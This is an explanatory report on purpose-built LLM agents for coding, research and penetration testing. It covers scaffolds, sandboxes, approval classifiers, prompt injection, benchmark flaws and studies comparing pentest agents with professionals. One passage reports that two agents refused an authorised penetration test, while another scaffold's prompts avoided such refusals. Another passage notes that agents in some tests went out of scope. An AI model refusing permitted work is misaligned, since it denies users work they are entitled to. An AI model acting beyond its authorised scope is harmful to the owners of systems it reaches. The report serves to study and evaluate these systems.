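# LLM agents built for research, coding and penetration testing, and their risks

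## What is a purpose-built LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can explain how to repair software but cannot open the file. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or someone stops it. A purpose-built agent is an LLM agent that its developers have equipped for one kind of work. The main kinds write software, test computer systems for security holes, or do research, which can mean searching the web and writing a cited report or running experiments and writing them up.

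The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI defines agents by their independence, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires that the model direct its own process and tool use. Defining an agent by the loop has a practical advantage over both because anyone with the logs can check whether a model's outputs triggered actions and whether the results were fed back to the model.

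### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies the instructions, tools, memory and limits, and carries out every action. The model only produces text. To run a command or open a web page, for example, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that the scaffold recognises.

The model receives a good deal of text before the user's request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the scaffold supplies general instructions, a definition of every available tool, a description of which files and networks the agent may use and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the folder the agent is working in (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

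Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, documents one small task from start to finish. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as intended.) The task takes four passes through the loop.

| Pass | What the model outputs | What the scaffold does | What joins the context |
|---|---|---|---|
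| Start | Nothing yet | Sends the request to the model | Instructions, tool definitions, the user's request |
| 1 | A call to run the tests | Runs them | The call and the test output: three failures |
| 2 | Calls to read auth.ts and its test file | Reads both files | The text of both files |
| 3 | A call to edit auth.ts and a call to run the tests again | Changes the file and reruns the tests | The edit and the new test output: all three pass |
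| 4 | A sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call | Ends the loop and shows the user the sentence | The closing message |

The context is everything the model works from when it produces its next output, and it grows with every pass. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole history each time, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one. The file the agent read in pass 2 is therefore still in the context in pass 3, when the model has to write an edit that fits it.

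The history cannot grow forever, because every model has a maximum context length and a long task may involve hundreds of tool calls. When the history nears that limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may not survive the summary. For example, it may omit "leave the customer database alone", typed by a user at the start of a long session. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the scaffold adds to every request.

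The loop ends when the model produces an output without a tool call. This rule doesn't check whether the work is right. In the example, the closing claim is credible because the tests ran one pass earlier, but the model could have produced the same sentence without running them. Operators can add firmer limits, such as a cap on spending or on the number of passes. A cap of two passes would have ended this job before the edit.

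The scaffold can also refuse a tool call. The refusal enters the context like any other result, so it does not by itself halt the agent. According to Anthropic, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### One model, several products

The same model becomes a different agent when it is put in a different scaffold. A model with a file editor, a test runner and a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system) for a company's code repository is a coding agent. A model with network scanners and notes on attack techniques is a security agent, and one with a search engine and a page reader is a research agent. Developers can also train the model further on material from the field, which is known as fine-tuning, but many do not.

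Security agents offer the clearest evidence of how much the scaffold contributes. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five open-source systems with each of four general-purpose models and counted the best of three attempts. With GPT-4o, the five systems completed between 27% and 39% of 104 web-security exercises. Adding missing tool documentation and usage instructions to the weakest system raised its score from 27% to 38%. Of eight representative systems in their survey, only one got its security knowledge from fine-tuning; the others put it in the prompt or looked it up in a document store.

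With GPT-5, the range rose to 40–49% and the relative gap between the systems roughly halved. Deng and colleagues conclude that much of this engineering made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Specialised tools were a partial exception. Cochise, a system equipped to attack Windows corporate networks, took over two of five machines in a simulated company network with GPT-5, while the other systems took over one each. But in a more general exercise it broke into only four of 13 machines, while its rivals broke into seven or eight. One extra machine out of five is weak evidence that specialisation helps, and Cochise seems to lose at least as much in generality as it gains.

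"Purpose-built" describes the product and does not limit what the model inside it can do. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding tool that can also help with anything a person can do from the command line, including research. The same command line can run a test suite or a network scanner. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) left coding-only products out of its list of general-purpose agents but included Claude Code, because it can do general work by writing code. A coding agent's instructions and permissions keep it to coding, along with whatever the model's training leads it to refuse.

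### Some security vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system should not allow, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. According to Deng and colleagues, the tester usually gathers information about the target, identifies its services and possible entry points, gains access, and then tries to extend that access to further accounts and machines.

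Permission separates such a test from a break-in. The scope of the test is the set of systems and actions that the owner or operator has authorised. The agent loop has no built-in notion of scope, so unless someone writes the scope into the instructions or enforces it in the scaffold or the network, the agent cannot distinguish a machine outside the test from any other machine it can reach.

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the agent's own command-running tool, and that tools supplied by outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to such outside tools.

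Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. It is possible because the agent's loop puts web pages and files in the same context as the user's request. SC Media, a security news outlet, reported in August 2026 that prompt injection ranked first for the third time running on the list of LLM application risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit software-security foundation. Few incidents have been reported, and the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement and the effort they spend on defences more than a count of damage done.

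### Capability, access and autonomy

An agent can easily have a lot of capability (what it can do) but little access (what it can reach) or autonomy (how long it acts without approval), or the reverse. Arguments about an agent's danger often conflate the three. A very strong model can do little damage if it can only read one folder, but the administrator's password to a live system that customers depend on would let even a weak model ruin that system with a single tool call.

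Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability and operating environment. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator gives commands and the agent carries out specific sub-tasks, while an observer only watches. An agent's access to tools varies independently of its autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts an unsupervised agent that has few tools with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

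Security practitioners use a similar division to explain accidents. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. The first two concern access, because they involve tools or permissions that the job does not need. OWASP gives the example of a tool that is meant to read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's. Capability is not on the list, which makes sense because the category covers harm from a model's own mistakes as well as from an attacker's manipulation. Excessive agency rose to third place in the 2026 ranking. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, a backer of the project, called it the risk on which expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly.

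The best figures on how much autonomy people give agents in practice come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), though they cover only that company's models. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Comparing these figures, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

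The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's figure measures the time a human would need and the other measures how long the agent ran. A fast agent might do hours of human work in 40 minutes. Users' habits are better evidence that autonomy is separate from capability. Newcomers let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work stretches compared with 5% for newcomers, so some of them had switched from approving actions in advance to watching and intervening.

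Those users had to switch approvals off themselves. By default, recent versions of Claude Code use a classifier, an automatic filter, to review most actions and block risky ones instead of asking the user.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, with the share falling from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see what later checks its customers ran.

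The three kinds of agent differ in all these respects. The table gives the usual arrangement, from which individual products depart.

| Kind | Usual tools | Where it runs | Who approves its actions | Typical worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | File editor, command line, test runner, code repository | A developer's computer or a hosted sandbox | The developer, an automatic filter, or nobody | Deleting data or breaking a live system |
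| Security agent | Command line, scanners, exploit tools | A machine with a network route to the target | A human tester at each step, or nobody once the test has begun | Attacking a system outside the scope |
| Research agent | Web search, page reader, sometimes code and experiments | Usually the provider's servers | Often nobody between the question and the report | Presenting a false finding as well supported |

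A coding agent's worst errors are the ones a user can't undo. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but it makes no such copy of a remote database or a deployed service. Research agents can do less damage, but they can run with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at the lowest level of autonomy and the "deep research" mode of the same product at levels three to five.

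### What developers disclose about safety

Academic researchers compile the AI Agent Index, a public database of what developers publish about their agents. In the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found ample information about capabilities but little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found the same imbalance in the second edition, which covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

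The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and only nine had a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Developers may have done tests they didn't publish, since the team worked from public documents and ran no tests of its own. However, developers had four weeks to submit corrections before publication, and four of them made substantive comments.

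Developers disclosed less about the safety of the more autonomous agents. Browser agents, which mostly act without giving the user a chance to step in, had 60% of their safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Of the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index website lists as having frontier levels of autonomy, only four have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. Many developers build on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and can cite that company's tests of the model. But those tests cannot cover the access and autonomy that the product adds through planning, tools and memory, which is where Staufer and colleagues locate the safety-critical behaviour.

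Coding agents are comparatively well documented. Claude Code was the only system with public information in all eight categories. It and Codex are also among the four with their own system card, a document in which the developer reports safety tests of that system. However, both come from large AI companies, and the Index includes only agents capable of general work. It therefore has little information about smaller coding products, and its 30 entries include no dedicated penetration-testing agent.

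## What do coding agents do, and what access do they get?

A coding agent turns a request in ordinary language into a change to a program. The request may be a sentence typed into a terminal, or an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with a project. The agent works on the project's repository, which contains the project's files and the history of changes to them. It usually delivers its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can inspect before someone merges them into the main version.

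### From request to pull request

The agent first finds the relevant code. A large repository doesn't fit into a model's context, so the agent searches for names and error messages from the request, opens the files that match and follows the references in them. Then it plans the change, which some products treat as a separate stage. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode can read files and run commands to explore, but normally can't edit the source until the user approves a written plan.

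The agent then alternates between editing and testing, as in the auth.ts example. When the tests pass, it puts its changes on a branch, a line of work separate from the main version, and opens a pull request. The *Application card* from the code-hosting site GitHub describes this sequence for its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. Someone assigns the agent an issue, and it creates a branch, writes and tests the code, scans it for security flaws and opens the pull request. Reviewers can comment on the pull request, and the agent revises its changes in response.

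How well a coding agent works depends partly on the tools that connect the model to the repository. The best-known early demonstration is *SWE-agent* (2024), a system from Princeton that gives the model an interface made for agents instead of the one people use. According to *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), careful design of that interface significantly improved the agent's ability to navigate repositories, edit code and run tests.

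The agent loop helps explain why coding agents benefit from interfaces built for them. A model that opens a 5,000-line file may receive every line, rather than the one screenful a person would see, and those lines take up space in its context on every later pass. It also can't see an editor underline a missing bracket, so it learns of the mistake only if a tool reports it. Stronger models probably need less help from the interface, as Deng and colleagues found for security agents. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* treats such interfaces as a stopgap and argues for redesigning software so that agents can call it directly.

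### Where the agent runs

A coding agent on a developer's own machine works among the developer's files and logins. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets the agent read files anywhere on the machine by default, although Cursor's *Run Modes* lists an option, added in October 2026, to require approval outside the project folder. The agent's edits take effect immediately, and Cursor's *Agent Security* warns that if a program reloads automatically when its code changes, the agent's code may run before the developer has read it.

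A cloud container is a temporary, isolated computer that the provider creates for the task. Running the agent there protects the developer's machine, and providers can also keep credentials out of the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases for Codex. During setup, the container can use the network to install the project's software, and it can use any passwords or keys that the developer has configured. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. Copilot's cloud agent also gets a fresh environment for each task, and it cannot access the secrets that GitHub stores for a project's automated workflows. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, because each runs on its own machine.

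Running an agent on an isolated machine doesn't protect the repository, because the agent needs to write to it. GitHub therefore lets Copilot push changes to only one branch. Copilot can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who asked for the work can't approve it either.

Agents can also run in a build pipeline, the software that automatically builds and tests every change to a project and sometimes releases it to users. Nobody is there to answer the agent's questions, so the operator has to decide in advance what it may do. In these runs, Claude Code refuses any call that would need approval unless the operator has pre-approved it or chosen another mode. OpenAI documents a Codex configuration for pipelines that can only read files and never asks for approval. Copilot can start work on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new issue. By default, it ignores events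 from people who lack permission to change the repository, because a stranger's text could otherwise end up in the agent's prompt.

### What needs approval

OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. The four products combine the two differently. The table shows their documented defaults, which users and administrators can change.

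| Product | Runs without asking | Needs approval, or is blocked | What people can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Edits in the working folder, most file reads, and other actions that a classifier passes | Releases to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage, merging a pull request that no human has approved | Nearly all prompts and checks |
| Codex, on a developer's machine | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder, without network access | Editing outside the folder, using the network | The sandbox and all approvals |
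| Cursor, on a developer's machine | Calls on an approved list, commands in the sandbox, and calls that a classifier passes | Calls that the classifier blocks, if the agent still wants to make them | The sandbox and the classifier |
| Copilot cloud agent | Work inside its temporary environment, pushing to one branch | Running the project's automated workflows, merging | The firewall, the security scans, the approval step for workflows |

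Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. It can run commands freely inside the project folder, though it can't alter the record of past changes. It needs permission only to leave the sandbox, and a user can let a second agent decide whether to grant it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this second agent as a reviewer of requests to leave the sandbox. It doesn't review what Codex does inside.

Claude Code relies more on a model's judgement. In auto mode, now the default, a second model checks most actions other than reading files and editing the working folder. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code strips out the contents of files and web pages, so an attacker's text on a page cannot reach it directly. It blocks many specific actions, including disabling a project's automatic checks, but lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the current repository,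 including the main one, unless the repository's own rules prevent that. This is much more access than Copilot gets.

A user's instructions also affect the decision. If the user types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it reads that instruction from the conversation, so the restriction can be lost when the conversation is summarized. A rule in the settings remains in force because, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces it rather than the model. Users must be more specific when loosening a restriction than when adding one. For example, general permission to overwrite history is not enough for the agent to overwrite a branch's history, and the user must name the branch.

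Cursor combines the two approaches. Its sandbox blocks network access except to a built-in list of sites, mostly sources of software packages but also all of GitHub. Commands that need more access go to a classifier that runs on a small, fast model. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent can try something else or ask the user to approve it.

Three of the products have a setting that removes nearly all of these limits, and Copilot's firewall can also be turned off. Even when the firewall is on, GitHub says it doesn't cover outside tool servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts, only processes the agent starts from its command line. Companies can control these settings instead of leaving them to individual developers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires its staff to keep Codex in the sandbox and to approve connections to unfamiliar sites.

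These defaults moved towards fewer approval prompts during 2026. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" option for new users on 22 May and made the classifier its recommended default a week later. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, and later versions extended it to every plan. Cursor's security page, however, still describes terminal commands as needing approval by default. Not all users have noticed the switch. In the Cursor forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that a pre-ticked box on a single approval had changed the mode for all future work. Cursor's staff conceded that the design was not clear enough about consent.

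### How people use the settings

The Anthropic study cited earlier for usage figures also measured how often Claude Code stopped on its own. On complex tasks, it paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). These percentages are approximate because Claude categorized the reasons.

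Pauses like these are a form of oversight that no permission setting guarantees. Auto mode may make them rarer because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, but Anthropic's study ended too early to measure this effect.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic suggests that many users were approving requests by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because most commands are harmless and should be approved, and a plan gives users far more to disagree with than a single command.

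Many users avoided the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of those rules were broad enough to cover practically any command. Agents therefore often had much wider access than the old defaults implied. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts, and outsiders can't check them, but they reflect badly enough on the company's earlier design to be believable.

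Access also matters more as use grows. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress

For about two years, developers compared coding agents by their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent receives the issue's description and the repository as it stood before the fix. It succeeds if its change passes tests it hasn't seen, which come from the pull request where human developers fixed the issue.

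OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped using it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions.

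OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. An agent that does exactly what the task asks will fail. In another task, the tests call a new function by a particular name, so a solution that works but uses a different name fails too.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that at least 16% of the whole benchmark has faulty tests. A model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score about 84%, barely above the leading models at the time. To score higher, a model would have to guess what the tests required or have memorized the original fix. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so memorization is a real possibility. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale might therefore reflect more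 memorization and no improvement in programming.

### What agents produce in real projects

The largest job documented in detail is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun and works at Anthropic, used Claude Code in 2026 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He ran 64 agents, 16 in each of four copies of the repository. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they translated 535,496 lines in about two days. Each set of changes went through two reviews meant to find faults.

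At first, none of the translated code compiled into a working program. Sumner had told the agents not to run Rust's build tool or any other slow command while they translated, so errors had accumulated unnoticed. The agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 of them.

The port took 11 days, and Sumner was busy for most of them. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Sumner describes reading the agents' output by hand and changing their workflow when he saw problems. The pull request added over a million lines. To trust it, he relied on adversarial review and a test suite with a million individual checks. The suite didn't depend on the programming language, so it could test both the old and new versions. The new version went into use, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program on his own computer.

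Few projects could repeat this. The old code specified exactly what the new code should do, an unusually thorough test suite could check whether it did, and the person in charge knew the program intimately and had access to his employer's unreleased model. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature usually has none of these advantages.

Data from ordinary teams show smaller, slower gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per person took until April 2026 to nearly double, ten months after the announcement, and little of the increase coincided with it. The additional pull requests were larger and had proportionally more features and bug fixes, so the developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the developers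 chose when and how heavily to use the tools, so some of the increase may reflect who adopted them and when.

The company's reviewers could not keep up, even though each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. They increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, looks beyond pull requests to finished software. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a repository, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the developer types, 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents added. But MIT Sloan reports that these developers started only 50% more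 projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

The gap between coding activity and releases looks even wider when measured in lines of code. Quartz (2026), citing the same study, reports a 741% increase in lines of code with the latest tools, but only a 20% increase in releases. Matching can't rule out that developers adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the coding figures. But that would not easily explain why the gains shrink so much between writing code and releasing it.

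Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. This means that making AI effort 10% cheaper relative to human effort raises the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. If we use the standard economic formula with that elasticity and assume equal weights for the two inputs, doubling AI effort while human effort stays fixed raises output by about 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The real weights may differ, but as long as the two kinds of effort substitute so poorly, human work limits how much faster coding can raise output.

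Code review is part of that human work, and it isn't clear that people neglect it everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code, which is a minimum because some AI use leaves no trace. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The difference disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors account for most of the unreviewed AI code.

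## How do penetration-testing agents work, and how good are they?

A penetration-testing agent works mainly from a command line, as a coding agent does, but its work is harder to score. A coding agent's work can be checked by running tests, but when a penetration-testing agent finds nothing, the system may be secure or the agent may have missed a flaw. Researchers have measured these agents on puzzles, on simulated networks and occasionally on live networks. The results differ so widely that a score means little unless you know what the agent attacked.

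### The stages of a test

The agent first maps the target with scanners, then looks for weaknesses such as outdated software, default passwords or folders that anyone can read. It confirms a suspected weakness, usually by using it to reach something that should have been off limits. That access often yields credentials for other machines, so the agent starts mapping again from its new position. At the end, it reports each flaw in enough detail for the owner to reproduce and fix it.

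The hard part of penetration testing is choosing between leads. Deng and colleagues describe a test as a broad search followed by a deep one, in which the tester surveys the target, follows a promising lead and has to judge when to give it up. Agents seem to be bad at this. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that they scored 0.41 on average on PentestEval, a set of 346 tasks that measures the stages of a test separately, and did worst at making decisions.

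In PentestGPT, the best-known early system, the model kept a tree of possible attack routes and proposed the next step, while a person ran every command and pasted the results back. On 13 practice machines, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 did on its own. By 2024, researchers were giving GPT-4 direct access to tools, and Fang and colleagues tested such an agent on 15 real, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Nearly all the systems described below run their own commands.

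### Planner, workers, memory and checker

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides a penetration-testing agent into three parts. A planner chooses the next step, an executor turns it into commands and runs them, and a perceptor converts the raw output into a form the planner can use. Larger systems add a memory for findings and a checker that examines them before they go into the report.

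ARTEMIS is a good example of a larger system. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI built it and released it as open source. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes its design. Before the test begins, ARTEMIS draws up a long to-do list, and its planner, called the supervisor, works through it. The supervisor leaves the probing to sub-agents, modified versions of Codex. It starts them, reads their logs, sends them follow-up instructions and stops them. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions, including which tools suit the task and what the scope allows. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor can assign a sub-agent to it and carry on. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and just under three on average.

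The supervisor keeps notes, and ARTEMIS divides a long test into sessions. At the end of each session, it summarises progress, clears the context and resumes from the summary. This let it work for 16 hours. On the same job, Codex reported that it was done after less than 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a simpler research agent, after just under two hours.

The checker, which Lin and colleagues call the triage module, first assesses whether a finding describes a real vulnerability, is in scope and is new. It then tries to reproduce the flaw. If the finding fails either step, it goes back to the supervisor with an explanation. Findings that pass get a severity rating and a written report.

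*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compares three agents of increasing complexity, each run three times with GPT-5 on 30 web-security puzzles. The simplest was a single agent. The next added an evaluator that could veto each action, and the most complex also had a planner. Each of the three solved 19 puzzles at least once, but the single agent solved only 12 in all three runs, while the most complex agent solved 16 and cost about a third less per puzzle. The planner mostly kept the agent from pursuing plausible but irrelevant ideas.

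Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19 puzzles, but in a single run. Even the most complex purpose-built agent averaged fewer than 18 per run. The tie therefore overstates how well the purpose-built agents did against Claude Code, although the comparison is rough because the models differed.

Adding components to an agent can also make it worse. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) compared 13 open-source penetration-testing agents with two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, on the same set of puzzles. The coding agents had only short prompts and general tools, yet they scored 69 and 72 points and beat most of the specialised systems. Six of the systems looked up attack techniques in a knowledge base. Three of these did markedly better without it, one rising from 42 points to 57, because the notes they retrieved often didn't match the target and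 misled them.

Wang and colleagues make the best case for a separate planner. They found that Claude Code outperformed every earlier system on a sample of 120 vulnerable applications, but that it lost track of long plans. Their system, CheckMate, uses a conventional program for planning, which records what each action requires and changes. CheckMate's success rate was over 20% higher than Claude Code's, and it cut time and cost by more than half.

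### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin and colleagues ran the most realistic published comparison between agents and people. The target was a large research university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines across 12 subnets (sections of the network). The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and the agents started from identical virtual machines. The agent ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten counted toward the comparison.

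Attacking a network that people depend on is risky, because a heavy scan alone can slow it down. A researcher therefore watched every agent session and could stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. No agent went out of scope, though other security agents have done so in tests.

Each accepted finding earned points for severity, from 1 for informational to 8 for critical, and for technical complexity, which was calculated from how hard the flaw was to detect (D) and to exploit (E). Exploiting the flaw earned D + E complexity points, while only confirming that it existed earned D − 0.2E. Suppose that a critical server still has its default password, and that D and E are both 3. Logging in would earn a total of 8 + 6 = 14 points, while confirming the problem without exploiting it would earn 8 + 2.4 = 10.4.

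The table shows the two versions of ARTEMIS, the other agents that found anything, and three of the professionals for comparison.

| Participant | Place out of 15 | Submitted | Accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
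| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while mapping the network. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its scaffold and prompts.

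The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 submissions were valid (82%). It had rated the two false ones high and critical severity, so a busy security team would have looked at them early. The GPT-5 version had five submissions rejected, four of them wrong and one a duplicate. Across all the agents in the table, 14 of 41 submissions were rejected (34%), compared with two of 71 (3%) for the professionals.

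Rejected submissions earned no points but were not penalized. Deducting just three points for each one would have moved ARTEMIS from second place to third.

The study's best-known cost comparison, $18 an hour for ARTEMIS against $60 for a professional, also needs care because the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. If spending was even over the run, that version cost about $66 per accepted finding and the GPT-5 version about $30. The professionals averaged 6.9 accepted findings each, or about $87 per finding at $60 an hour for ten hours. These figures exclude the cost of the people who watched the agents, and they count trivial and critical findings equally.

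ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-access device with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, noticed the device, reported two minor faults in it and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Modern browsers refused to open the server's login page, but ARTEMIS could reach it from the command line. Working without a graphical interface also caused some of ARTEMIS's mistakes. It reported successful logins after the server returned a code meaning "OK", but a person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the server had sent it back to the login page.

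Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting one.

A test with one network and ten people can't show how agents compare with professionals in general. The network was mostly Unix machines, so the result may not apply to a company that runs on Windows or in the cloud. Second and third place were only 5.2 points apart, less than the value of one critical finding. Each version of ARTEMIS had a single ranked run, and another run might have gone differently. Professional tests usually last one to two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up on what they find. The IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

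According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the professionals had approached this same network. If the ranked runs used that version, ARTEMIS may have been partly tuned to the target.

### How these agents fail

Company networks often run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, passwords and permissions. An attacker who takes over one account can sometimes work up to an administrator's, so these networks are a good test of how well agents carry out long attacks. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) tests Cochise, the specialised system mentioned earlier, on a simulated network of five Windows machines. The agent starts inside the network, as though an attacker had already got in. A planner sets the strategy, and an executor carries out each task.

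The researchers tested Cochise with five model configurations, ran each one six times for up to two hours, and counted the user accounts it fully took over. With OpenAI's o1 as planner and GPT-4o as executor, a run cost $23 on average. The researchers recommend rebuilding the network after each run because the agent's actions are "invasive and destructive". The low price per run therefore doesn't include the damage such an agent could do to a live system, where nobody can simply restore the whole network afterwards.

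Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs to find out why agents fail. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used the wrong syntax or misread the output. Better tools and documentation can fix these problems. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but managed the attack badly. It forgot a password it had found, committed too soon to one route, kept exploring without attacking, or completed separate steps without combining them.

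The main cause of the agents' failures depends on the length of the attack. On web puzzles that take one to three steps, 68% of failures came from missing tools or knowledge. On the simulated company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% came from poor planning or lost information.

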